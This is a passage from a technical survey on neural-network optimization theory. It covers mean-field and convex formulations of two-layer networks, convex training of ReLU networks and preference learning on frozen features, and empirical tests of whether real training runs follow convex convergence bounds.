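$$J(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i\,\phi(w; x_i),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the loss derivative on example $i$, as before. If $J(w)$ is negative, adding a small share of neurons with weights $w$ lowers the loss. Under gradient flow, with steps scaled up by $m$ to compensate for the factor $1/m$, each neuron follows $dw_j/dt = -\nabla J(w_j)$. It therefore responds only to the slope of $J$ at its own position.

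In the two-weight model, $J(a,b) = (f-1)\,ab$. If all neurons are at the origin, the gradient of $J$ there is zero, so they don't move. But $J(1,1) = -1$, and replacing 1% of the neurons with neurons at $(1,1)$ would lower the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49. A distribution can therefore be stationary for gradient flow without being a minimum, even though the loss is convex in $\mu$.

Training by moving neurons is steepest descent in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far neurons must travel to turn one distribution into another. In *Statistical Optimal Transport*, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) show that this flow, started from a finite set of neurons, is ordinary gradient flow on the weights up to a change of time scale. The usual guarantees would require the loss to be convex along paths on which neurons travel, and they note that in general it is not. In the two-weight model,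 the straight path from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ passes through the origin, where the loss rises to $\frac12$.

### What a diverse start guarantees

Gradient flow can still find the global minimum if some neurons start in a good direction. In the two-weight model, let $p$ be the average of $(a+b)^2/4$ over the neurons at the start, and $q$ the average of $(a-b)^2/4$. During training every sum $a+b$ grows by the same factor $e^\tau$ and every difference $a-b$ shrinks by that factor, so

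$$f = p\,e^{2\tau} - q\,e^{-2\tau},$$

where $\tau$ keeps increasing as long as $f$ is below 1. If $p = 0$, the output can never rise above 0. If $p$ is positive, however small, the output reaches the target. Suppose that one neuron in a million starts at $(1,1)$ and all the others at $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. That neuron then grows to a thousand times its starting size and produces the whole output.

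Chizat and Bach proved a general version in 2018 for neurons such as $a\,\sigma(v^\top x)$ with the ReLU, whose contribution quadruples when all their weights double. If the starting distribution covers every direction in weight space and the infinite-width flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The simplified proof that Bach and Chizat give for smooth neurons has four steps:

1. Describe each neuron by its direction and its mass, meaning its squared length. In a direction $u$ of length 1, mass grows at the relative rate $-4J(u)$, so neurons in directions with negative $J$ grow exponentially.
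2. The flow moves directions around smoothly. If the neurons cover all directions at the start, they still do at any finite time.
3. Suppose the flow converges to a limit at which $J$ is negative somewhere. Choose a region of directions where $J$ is below some negative value and rises across the boundary. Late in training, neurons cannot leave this region, and their mass keeps growing exponentially, which contradicts convergence.
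4. At the limit, $J$ is therefore nowhere negative, and it is zero wherever there are neurons. Because the loss is convex in $\mu$, any other distribution has at least the limit's loss plus its own average of $J$, so the limit is a global minimum.

The proof uses convexity only in its last step, to turn a local test of optimality into a global one. The rest of the proof shows that the neurons eventually test every direction.

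The theorem applies only at infinite width, and it does not guarantee that the flow converges or give a rate of convergence. For the ReLU, which has a kink, the full result needs stronger assumptions on the data and the initialization. In their 2021 simulations, Bach and Chizat trained ReLU networks on two-dimensional inputs whose targets came from a network with 4 neurons. Training could miss the global minimum with 5 neurons, but with 100 or 1,000 the neurons lined up with those of the target network. Training also succeeded with 20 neurons, which the theorem does not explain.

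### Noise and a rate of convergence

Adding random noise to every gradient step, a method known as mean-field Langevin dynamics, gives a convergence rate. In the infinite-width limit, noisy training minimises

$$Q(\mu) = \mathcal{L}(\mu) + \int g(w)\,\mu(w)\,dw + \lambda\int \mu(w)\log\mu(w)\,dw,$$

where $\mu(w)$ is now a density, $g$ is a penalty on large weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. The last term is the negative entropy, which is lowest when the neurons are spread out. It makes $Q$ strictly convex in $\mu$, so the minimiser is unique, and the noise stops neurons from getting stuck at a bad stationary point.

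Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that $Q$ converges to its minimum at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t/\nu}$. Their proof compares $\mu_t$ with the distribution $\tilde\mu_t$ that the neurons would settle into if the outputs stopped changing. Two inequalities, both in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\mu_t$ and $\tilde\mu_t$, give the rate:

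- Because the loss is convex in $\mu$, the excess of $Q$ over its minimum is at most $\lambda$ times this divergence.
- By a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\nu$, moving the neurons lowers $Q$ at a rate of at least $2\lambda^2/\nu$ times the same divergence.

The log-Sobolev inequality is the analogue for distributions of the PL condition. Combined with convexity along mixtures, it compensates for the lack of convexity along the paths that neurons take.

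This inequality needs a strong penalty on large weights. The curvature of $a\,\sigma(v^\top x)$ in its own weights can grow in proportion to $|a|$, while ordinary weight decay has constant curvature. Zhang and colleagues therefore use penalties that grow at least as fast as the cube of the weights. In 2022, they knew of no rate for ordinary weight decay with standard two-layer networks. Their theorem also assumes a smooth nonlinearity, a loss with bounded slope and continuous time.

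The guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. For a fourth-power penalty, it has the form $c\,e^{-C/\lambda}$, with constants that depend on the problem. With $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the exponential factor is about $10^{-44}$. Stronger noise increases the guaranteed rate, but it moves the minimiser of $Q$ further from that of the original loss.

### Finite width and more layers

Real networks have finitely many neurons and take finite steps, so they only approximate the mean-field limit. For three-layer networks, Pham and Nguyen prove that no weight differs from its counterpart in the limit by more than

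$$e^{K(1+T^K)}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \sqrt\eta\Big)$$

up to a logarithmic factor, with high probability. Here $m$ is the smaller of the two hidden widths, $\eta$ the step size, $T$ the training time and $K$ a constant. The bound does not depend on the input dimension, but it grows at least exponentially with time. With $K = 1$ and $T = 10$, an error of 0.1 would take about 360 billion neurons, even with infinitely small steps. In earlier experiments that Pham and Nguyen cite, a width of about 1,000 was typically enough for networks trained on real data to show mean-field behaviour.

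In a network with more than two layers, the output is no longer linear in one distribution of neurons, because neurons in different layers share weights. Pham and Nguyen nevertheless prove, without relying on convexity, that if a three-layer network in the mean-field limit converges in a suitable sense, it reaches a global minimum. As long as the first-layer neurons are diverse enough to build any function of the input, training can stop only where the derivative of the loss with respect to the output averages to zero at almost every input. This condition guarantees a global minimum even for some losses that are not convex in the output.

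Networks with four or more layers have a new problem. Nguyen and Pham (2021), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, prove that if the starting weights are independent and identically distributed, then in common architectures all the weights of a middle layer shift by the same amount during training. Each of these layers behaves as if it had only one trainable parameter. For deeper networks, they prove convergence to a global minimum when the starting weights are correlated in a special way that prevents this collapse. The result again assumes that training converges, and it gives no estimate of how long training takes.

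### An exact convex program for ReLU networks

In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen found a convex training problem for two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay that is exact at finite width. Let $X$ be the matrix with one training input per row. A neuron with inner weights $w$ outputs $(Xw)_+$ on the training data, where the subscript $+$ replaces negative entries with zero. Its activation pattern is a diagonal matrix $D$ whose diagonal entries are 1 for examples that activate the neuron and 0 for the rest. Then $(Xw)_+ = DXw$, which is linear in $w$ as long as the pattern stays the same.

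The reformulation lists every pattern that any $w$ can produce, $D_1, \dots, D_P$, and gives each pattern two weight vectors, $v_i$ for positive contributions and $v'_i$ for negative ones. In the notation of Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *Fixing the NTK*, apart from constants, the program is

$$\min_{v,\,v'}\;\ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i - v'_i),\,y\Big) + \beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\| + \|v'_i\|\big),$$

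subject to $(2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge 0$ and the same for $v'_i$. These constraints ensure that each vector really produces its pattern. The output is linear in the variables and the constraints are linear inequalities, so the problem is convex for any convex loss $\ell$.

It has the same minimum as the original problem for three reasons:

1. Weight decay charges a neuron $\frac\beta2(\|w\|^2 + a^2)$. Doubling $w$ and halving the output weight $a$ leaves the output unchanged, so the best choice is to balance the two. The penalty is then $\beta\|w\||a|$, or $\beta\|v\|$ with $v = |a|w$.
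2. Two neurons with the same pattern and output weights of the same sign can merge into one by adding their vectors. The outputs on the training data stay the same, and the penalty cannot rise, because $\|v_1+v_2\| \le \|v_1\| + \|v_2\|$. Every network therefore corresponds to a solution of the convex program that is at least as good.
3. Conversely, every non-zero $v_i$ or $v'_i$ corresponds to one neuron with balanced weights. The original network only has to be wide enough to hold them all, and $n + 1$ neurons always suffice for a network with one output.

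Take a single example with input 1 and target 1, the squared loss $\frac12(f-1)^2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Only a neuron that is active on this example and has a positive output weight can lower the loss, so the program reduces to minimising $\frac12(v-1)^2 + 0.1v$ over $v \ge 0$. This gives $v = 0.9$ and an objective of 0.095. If gradient descent starts from a single neuron with a negative inner weight, the data contributes no gradient, and weight decay shrinks both weights towards zero, where the objective is 0.5.

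The sum of norms is a group-lasso penalty, which sets most of the $v_i$ exactly to zero and so selects a few patterns. This selection lets the program learn features even though it is affine in its variables. Its features $D_iX$ are also fixed before the optimisation, but the list contains every pattern a neuron could have on the data.

Dwaraknath and colleagues make the comparison with the tangent kernel precise for gated ReLU networks, in which a separate vector determines when a neuron is active. Their convex program has no inequality constraints and is equivalent to choosing the best weighted average of the $P$ kernels $D_iXX^\top D_i$ and fitting a kernel machine with it. On the training data, the infinite-width tangent kernel is also a weighted average of these kernels, but each weight is the probability that a random Gaussian vector produces the pattern $D_i$. Unlike the weights in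 the convex program, these probabilities do not depend on the labels.

### How many patterns are there?

The number of patterns is of order $r(n/r)^r$, where $r$ is the rank of the data matrix. This is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $r$, but it grows rapidly with $r$. With 1,000 examples of rank 10, it is about $10 \times 100^{10} = 10^{21}$. Image and text data usually have a much higher rank.

Practical methods therefore sample patterns by drawing random vectors $u$ and recording which entries of $Xu$ are non-negative, then solve the program with only those patterns. This smaller problem is still convex. With the constraints in place, each solution is a real ReLU network, so a poor sample can give a suboptimal network but not an invalid solution. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, cite proofs that the sampled program has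 the same optimum as the original problem under mild conditions, and that the difference is small otherwise.

Some patterns are very unlikely to be drawn at random. *Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyses inputs with two coordinates, where $n$ examples in general position produce $2n$ patterns. For random inputs, Gaussian sampling draws the rarest pattern with probability of order $1/n^2$. With 1,000 examples, finding all 2,000 patterns would take around two million draws. Wang and colleagues instead pick a training input at random and rotate it by 90 degrees in either direction, which produces each pattern with the same probability. This reduces the number of draws needed to about 15,000. They do not extend the analysis to higher dimensions, where no method can list all the patterns.

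### Convex problems that are hard to solve

Because the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, adding some neuron will lower it unless it is already minimal. Convexity does not help find that neuron, because the search means minimising $J(w)$ over the weights of one neuron, which is a non-convex problem. *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* (Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) points out that an algorithm Bach proposed in 2017 has to solve such a potentially hard problem at every step.

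They study functions of the form

$$f(x) = \int \sigma(w^\top x)\,a(w)\,d\mu_0(w),$$

where $\mu_0$ is a fixed distribution of inner weights and $a(w)$ is the output weight of neuron $w$. Among all functions of this form that fit $n$ examples exactly, they look for the one with the smallest $\int|a(w)|^p\,d\mu_0(w)$. This problem is convex for every $p \ge 1$. With $p = 2$ it is a kernel machine, which cannot represent a single ReLU neuron with a finite penalty. With $p = 1$, the penalty is the $\mathcal{F}_1$ norm, which is finite for a single neuron.

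For $p > 1$, Celentano and colleagues prove that random features approximate the solution well with a number of features polynomial in $n$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound is $n^2$ features for $p$ between 1.5 and 2, $n^6$ for $p = 1.1$ and $n^{51}$ for $p = 1.01$. At $p = 1$ the bound no longer holds, and they show this is unavoidable because learning with the $\mathcal{F}_1$ norm is NP-hard under a randomised reduction. This means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their reduction starts from the problem of finding a flat boundary that separates noisy yes and no examples, which earlier work had proved NP-hard.

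This hardness also limits what can be proved about gradient descent. Bach and Chizat show that if all the weights of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network are trained on separable data with the logistic loss, and its predictions converge up to scale, the limit is the classifier with the smallest $\mathcal{F}_1$ norm for its margin. A general proof that a moderately wide network reaches this classifier quickly would come close to giving an efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem, so fast convergence rates probably need assumptions about the data.

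Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid listing activation patterns, but their program is hard in another way. They describe each neuron by a vector containing its weights and the positive and negative parts of $Xw$. They represent the network by the sum of the outer products of these vectors with themselves, a square matrix with $c + d + 2n$ rows for $d$ inputs, $c$ outputs and $n$ training examples. The loss is convex in this matrix, whose size does not depend on the width. If the network is wide enough, the convex program has the same minimum as ordinary training with weight decay.

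The difficulty is that part of the matrix must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of products $zz^\top$ in which no entry of $z$ is negative. The set of such matrices is convex, but optimising over it is NP-hard and can encode problems such as finding the best assignment of facilities to locations.

Prakhya and colleagues therefore relax the constraint. They require only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and that the relevant entries are non-negative, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. The relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the training loss, which gradient descent alone cannot provide. On a small spiral dataset with weak weight decay, the bound was 11.66, while the best of five runs of stochastic gradient descent on a network with 300 neurons reached 15.16. The true minimum lies between the two. With stronger weight decay, the values were much closer,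 at 16.24 and 16.59.

They also used a heuristic to turn the relaxed solutions into networks, then tested the networks on real data. The table shows the results with the stronger weight decay.

| Data | Training examples | Time for the relaxed program | Its test accuracy | Gradient descent | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 75 | 39 seconds | 98.7% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Ionosphere radar | 175 | 1.2 hours | 92.0% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
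| Banknotes | 685 | 29 hours | 86.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Handwritten digits, 20 features | 1,000 | 18 hours | 79.4% | 81.8% | 86.3% |

The accuracies are slightly inflated because Prakhya and colleagues chose decision thresholds based on test accuracy. Adding a bias term to the neurons raised the banknote result to 99.1%. But the matrix already has over four million entries for 1,000 digits, and ten times as many examples would make it about a hundred times larger.

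### Preference learning on frozen features

Convex reformulations become practical when a small network learns from the features of a large pretrained model. Feng and Pilanci apply this to preference learning, which adapts a language model using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their method, COALA, freezes the language model and trains a two-layer ReLU network on its internal features in two phases. The first phase solves the convex program with sampled patterns and the squared loss. The second keeps the inner weights fixed and refits the output weights to the preference data. This refit is a logistic regression, so it is also convex.

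They compared COALA with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that adjusts the language model itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and a dataset of educational conversations, COALA used 17.6% of DPO's computation and ran on one consumer graphics card. On a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, the win rates after adjustment for length were 40.9% for COALA and 40.7% for DPO. When both methods trained on film reviews instead, the rates were 27.6% for COALA and 21.8% for DPO. In a blind survey of 107 people, COALA's win rate on the educational data was 39.1%, against 28.8% for DPO.

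The convexity guarantee covers only part of the system. Each phase reaches the minimum of its own problem, but the two phases minimise different losses, so together they may not find the best two-layer network for the preference data. Feng and Pilanci also stress that the convex part models which of two responses people prefer, not the probabilities the language model gives to whole texts. Convex training cannot recover what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one if the frozen features do not contain it, which Feng and Pilanci consider likely for nuanced creative writing.

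## Do networks in practical use train as if their loss were convex?

The theorems about near-convexity do not cover the language models and image classifiers used in practice, which are far narrower than the proofs require. Researchers can still test whether such networks train as convex theory predicts. Some check whether the loss satisfies the inequalities of a convex function at the points a training run visits, with mixed results. Others compare loss curves with a convergence bound for convex functions and find that it fits very well, even for models with billions of parameters.

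### Measuring convexity along a training run

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested the tangent inequality for convex functions during ordinary training. (They later retitled the paper *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*. The figures here come from the first version, of July 2024.) Let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the loss on the batch used at step $t$, and let $\phi$ be a reference point. Their convexity gap is

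$$\text{gap}_t = \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_t(\phi) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)^\top(\theta_t - \phi).$$

The gap is never positive for a convex loss, and a check on logistic regression confirmed this. When the reference point is the previous parameters $\theta_{t-1}$, the gap measures convexity over a single step.

Proofs for convex functions also compare the current parameters with a distant solution. To test this, Tran and colleagues took the final parameters $\hat\theta$ of an earlier training run and computed the convexity ratio

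$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^T \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)^\top(\theta_t-\hat\theta)}{\sum_{t=1}^T \big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\big)},$$

using the full dataset or a very large batch to estimate $\mathcal{L}$. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. The standard proof for stochastic gradient descent limits the numerator to order $\sqrt T$, and convexity turns this into a limit on the excess loss.

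If the ratio is $K$, with $0 < K < 1$, the same proof gives a bound $1/K$ times larger. At the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, a ratio of 0.1 means the same guarantee takes 100 times as many steps. If the ratio is negative, the proof fails.

Tran and colleagues trained each of four networks with both AdamW, which adapts the step size for every parameter, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

| Network and data | Average gap to the previous step | Convexity ratio |
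|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10 | Negative, as for a convex loss | Above 0.5 |
| BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on web text | Changes sign | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a text collection | Negative | Negative |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | Positive | Negative |

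Convex arguments could therefore explain the CIFAR-10 run and, with a much weaker guarantee, the BERT run. They could not explain the other two, at least with the chosen reference point.

### Why the two measurements can disagree

On GPT-2 the loss looked convex from one step to the next, but the ratio was negative, which means that the gradient, on balance, pointed the parameters away from the endpoint of the earlier run. The new run may have been heading for a different solution.

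The two-weight model with loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$ shows how much the reference point matters. Start training at $a = b = s$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal and moves them to the solution $(1,1)$. At each point on the way, the gradient term divided by the excess loss, which is the convexity ratio for a single step, is

$$\frac{4s}{1+s} \text{ relative to } (1,1), \qquad -\frac{4s}{1-s} \text{ relative to } (-1,-1).$$

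At $s = 0.5$ the ratio is 1.33 for the solution that training reaches and $-4$ for the other one, although both fit the data perfectly. Large networks have many equivalent solutions, because reordering their neurons doesn't change their output. If the earlier GPT-2 run began from different random weights, a negative ratio might be weak evidence about the path the new run took.

Conversely, the gap can be positive where the ratio is above 1. Along $a = b$, the curvature of the loss in the direction of travel is $3s^2 - 1$, which is negative until $s \approx 0.58$. The ratio relative to $(1,1)$ reaches 1 at $s = \frac13$. Between these two points the loss curves downwards, so a small step has a positive gap, but the inequality that convergence proofs need still holds.

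The results on ImageNet are harder to explain away, because even the gap between neighbouring steps was positive there. Tran and colleagues restarted their running averages at every epoch on the image datasets, so the first steps of training are unlikely to be the only cause. They didn't do this for BERT and GPT-2, so early training may have affected those averages throughout.

### Early and late training

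Later work suggests that training looks more convex after an initial phase. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found little negative curvature in the Hessian throughout training. The loss also always looked convex between pairs of possible next steps from the same point. After the early phase, mixtures of parameter settings from one run almost always had a lower loss than the settings themselves. But the paper cites earlier experiments in which the loss rises a lot along the straight line from an early point in training to the end of the run.

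Averaging the parameters is a simple test of convexity on a larger scale, because a convex loss at the average of several parameter settings can't exceed the average of their losses. Defazio (2026) reports in *ScheduleFree+* that averaging all the parameter settings from an ordinary training run gives terrible losses or no usable number. An ordinary run as a whole therefore fails this test, although a later stretch of it may pass.

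If a convex theory describes practical training, it is probably the one for Lipschitz losses, which may have kinks. Tran and colleagues estimated smoothness constants between $10^3$ and $10^6$ in many of their runs. They also measured the inner product of the gradient at the new parameters with the step just taken. In the theory for smooth losses, this product should be negative because the step should not overshoot, but its average was positive in almost every experiment.

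An overshoot is compatible with convexity, though. For a convex loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})^\top(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t),$$

so the right-hand side can be positive while the loss falls. GPT-2 was the one exception, with a negative average, but it became positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data or changed the dataset. This is another reason to be cautious about the GPT-2 results.

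### A convex bound with the shape of real loss curves

The earlier $1/\sqrt T$ guarantee for Lipschitz losses concerns the average of the parameters over the run. In practice people use the final parameters, and for these Aaron Defazio and colleagues proved a bound in 2023 that allows any sequence of step sizes $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_T$. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the step sizes from step $k$ to the end, and $Q_k$ the sum of their squares. If the loss is convex and the gradients on each batch have a root mean square size of at most $G$, then

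$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_T)] - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) \le \frac{D^2}{2S_1} + \frac{G^2}{2}\left(\frac{Q_1}{S_1} + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k\,Q_k}{S_{k+1}\,S_k}\right).$$

The first term measures how far training still has to go, and it shrinks with more steps. The terms with $G^2$ measure the error added by noisy steps, especially those near the end.

In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025), Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues compared this bound with the validation loss of language models similar to Llama under two common step-size schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the step size along a cosine curve. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. When the cooldown begins, the measured loss drops suddenly, and so does the bound.

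The formulas give the following values for a run of 100,000 steps, with the best constant or peak step size for each schedule.

| Schedule | Bound on the excess loss, in units of $DG/\sqrt T$ | Best peak step size, in units of $D/(G\sqrt T)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Constant, then linear cooldown over the last fifth | 2.2 | 0.51 |
| Cosine | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| Linear decay from the start | 2.0 | 1.00 |

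With a constant step size, the first number grows like $\sqrt{\ln T}$ while the others stay fixed. For the schedule with a cooldown, the bound falls by half in the last fifth of training, from about 4.5 just before the cooldown starts to 2.2 at the end. Schaipp and colleagues found that the drop is clearly visible only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero. This fits the measurements of Tran and colleagues on GPT-2 and ImageNet, where the gradient norms hardly fell, or even rose, as the loss decreased.

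Schaipp and colleagues also found the drop in worst-case examples they constructed by computer, and when they minimised the largest error of a small linear system with two unknowns. The drop can therefore occur without a neural network or a non-convex loss. They also showed that the older kind of bound, which applies to the best loss seen so far, does not resemble real loss curves.

The bound gives practical advice too. It says that the best step size falls like $1/\sqrt T$ as runs get longer, and that the best peak is about twice as high for the cosine schedule as for the schedule with a short cooldown. Both agree with earlier experiments. Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to change how they trained models with 124 and 210 million parameters:

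- They had tuned the step size for 50,000 steps and wanted to train for longer. For 100,000 steps, the theory suggested cutting the step size to 52.5% after 40,000 steps, and for 200,000 steps to 37.5%. This lowered the validation loss by around 0.01, which would otherwise have taken about 6% or 7% more training.
- They had tuned the 124-million-parameter model for a cooldown over the last 20% of the run and wanted to switch to linear decay. The theory suggested doubling the step size, and this was almost exactly the best value in their experiments. The final loss was 2.9535 instead of 2.9660.

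The bound covers plain stochastic gradient descent, but the language models were trained with AdamW. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why a convex theory matches non-convex training so closely.

### Fitting the constants and extrapolating

The values of $D$, $G$ and the lowest loss are unknown for a real network, so Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, keep the form of the bound and fit all three to the data. The fitted values no longer have their original meaning, partly because the proof doesn't cover optimisers such as AdamW.

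They fitted the constants to half of each run and predicted the other half. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet and on GPT-2, with several optimisers and schedules, the fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, so it accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the loss. One schedule raised and lowered the step size periodically, and the predicted loss rose and fell with it. The fits were close only after a short initial period.

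For final losses they use a simpler formula. If $\eta$ is the peak step size, the bound for schedules such as cosine and linear decay has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_\infty + \frac{q_1^2}{\eta T} + q_2^2\,\eta.$$

The best step size is $\eta = q_1/(q_2\sqrt T)$, which gives an excess loss of $2q_1q_2/\sqrt T$. Bu, Xu and Mao tested this with 240 GPT-2 runs of between 100 and 500,000 steps. Beyond about 2,500 steps, the final losses lay close to a straight line when plotted against $1/\sqrt T$, and the line extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer. The best step size for a model with 0.1 billion parameters also carried over to one with 7 billion. This prediction is incomplete because their law lets both the limiting loss and the slope of the line depend on the model's size.

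They also refitted published losses of 15 language models from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.978 for each. But each fit used only 3 to 10 training lengths to determine two constants. The fitted limiting loss was 2.016 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 2.053 for one with 12.6 billion, although a larger model should be able to reach a lower loss. The constants are probably less certain than the high $R^2$ suggests.

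Defazio obtained even smoother curves with Schedule-Free Learning, a method that keeps the step size high and uses a running average of the parameters as the model. It computes gradients at a point close to this average, which avoids the failure of plain averaging. He fitted the loss curve with

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{t+b}} + c,$$

where $b$ allows for an irregular start. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), he fitted the three constants to the stretch between 5% and 15% of the run. The formula then predicted nearly the same losses as he measured in the rest of the run. Defazio concludes that it is a mistake to dismiss the convex $1/\sqrt t$ rate as unrealistic for neural networks.

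Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combined a curve of this kind with a power law for the final loss. They observed that the loss curves of runs of different sizes have the same shape once time and loss are rescaled. They fitted this shape to runs with up to 4.16 billion parameters and then forecast the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%.

They then forecast the loss curve of a Microsoft language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose training used about 130 times more compute than the smaller runs that supplied the curve's shape. The forecast used that shape, the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints and Microsoft's own power law for final losses. The predictions were off by 0.34% on average and by 0.68% at most.

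The formula for the shape, the $1/\sqrt T$ scaling of the step size and the idea of leaving out an initial period come from convex theory. Leaving out that period cut the average error on the 7-billion-parameter model from 0.71% to 0.16%. But convexity does not imply that models of different sizes share one shape, or that their final losses follow a power law, and the forecast for the Microsoft model depends on both. Microsoft's runs scaled the step size like $T^{-0.573}$, and another set of runs that Bu, Han and colleagues analysed scaled it like $1/T$. The curves from these runs also collapsed onto a common shape, so the shared shape doesn't depend on using the scaling that is best for convex problems.

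### How much does a good fit prove?

A formula with three free constants can fit many smooth curves. For example, suppose the loss is $t^{-0.3}$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over training. On the last three quarters of the run, $a/\sqrt{t+b}+c$ with $a = 0.651$, $b = 0.074$ and $c = 0.372$ matches it to about 0.1%, with $R^2$ above 0.999. But the fitted limit of 0.372 is wrong, because the true loss goes to zero as $t$ grows. A good fit to a single run is therefore weak evidence for the $1/\sqrt t$ rate, and the fitted limiting loss may be wrong.

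Extrapolation is a harder test. Fitting the same formula to $t^{-0.3}$ between 5% and 15% of the run predicts a final loss of 1.08 instead of 1, which misses about a ninth of the remaining fall. Judging by his description, Defazio's forecast over the same range was much closer, which is good evidence that his curves fall roughly like $1/\sqrt t$.

The evidence on step sizes is less uniform. Convex theory gives an exponent of 0.5 for how the best step size depends on the length of training. Bu, Xu and Mao list earlier attempts to measure this exponent, which found 0.125, 0.32, 0.38, 0.42, 0.65 and 0.70, and some rules don't depend on the length at all.

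Even a true $1/\sqrt t$ rate would not establish convexity. The bound is an upper limit for the worst convex problem, and many convex problems converge much faster, so convexity alone doesn't predict that the loss will follow the bound closely.

The formula for the final loss could also arise in other ways. Its derivation needs one term that falls like $1/(\eta T)$ and another that grows like $\eta$, and any training process with these two terms has a best step size of order $1/\sqrt T$. For example, the parameters may move slowly down a valley while noisy steps bounce them between its walls. Smaller steps reduce the bouncing, which would explain the sudden drop in loss during the cooldown. Defazio notes that such a valley could be convex, but the explanation works equally well if the valley bends.

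The fits also apply only to the training loss. When a network overfitted severely, Bu, Xu and Mao could still predict its training loss but no longer its test loss. Language models that see each piece of text once largely avoid this problem because their training and test losses are close.

### How a non-convex loss can obey the bound

The proof of the bound uses convexity only at the points that training visits. Bu, Xu and Mao state two conditions that are enough. One compares each point of the run with a solution $\theta^*$,

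$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) \le \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)^\top(\theta_t-\theta^*),$$

and the other is the same inequality with an earlier point $\theta_s$ in place of $\theta^*$. A function that satisfies the inequality for $\theta^*$ at every $\theta$ is called star-convex. Its loss never rises above the straight line from any point to the solution, but it can have a complicated shape between two other points. Training needs even less, because the inequality has to hold only along its own path. Bu, Xu and Mao cite 2019 experiments in which stochastic gradient descent followed a path of this kind. The condition differs from the PL condition, which requires a large gradient but does not say in which direction it points.

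Negative curvature can therefore be harmless if training never moves along it, as in the wide linear network. In the two-weight model, both conditions hold from $s \approx 0.58$ onwards, although the loss as a whole is not convex.

Tran and colleagues' gap tests the condition on earlier points for two neighbouring steps, and their ratio tests the condition on the solution, summed over the run. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, both measurements were evidence against convexity, but Bu, Xu and Mao's formula fitted the loss curves of the same architecture and dataset with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. The two results came from different runs, and the ratio used only one endpoint. If both results hold in a single run, though, the formula must fit for some reason other than convexity.

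Three experiments could help to decide between the explanations:

- **Measure the inequalities in the run that the formula fits.** The reference point should be the endpoint of that same run, and the comparison should start after the initial period. A ratio well above zero would support the convex explanation, and a negative one would count strongly against it.
- **Compare the fitted constants with real distances and gradients.** For plain stochastic gradient descent, one can measure $D$ and $G$ directly. If the loss were higher than the bound with these values, one of the conditions must have failed. If it were far lower, the bound would be true but would not explain why the loss follows its shape.
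- **Average the parameters over different stretches of training.** A stretch on which the average has a higher loss than its members have on average is not convex, however well the formula fits.

### Fitting the bound does not make a network lazy

Bu, Xu and Mao mention the convexity of infinitely wide networks as one reason to expect convex-like training, but the bound requires no assumption about the tangent kernel. In the two-weight model, the kernel is $a^2 + b^2 = 2s^2$, which triples between $s \approx 0.58$ and the solution at $s = 1$. Both conditions hold throughout this range, so the bound applies even though the features change substantially.

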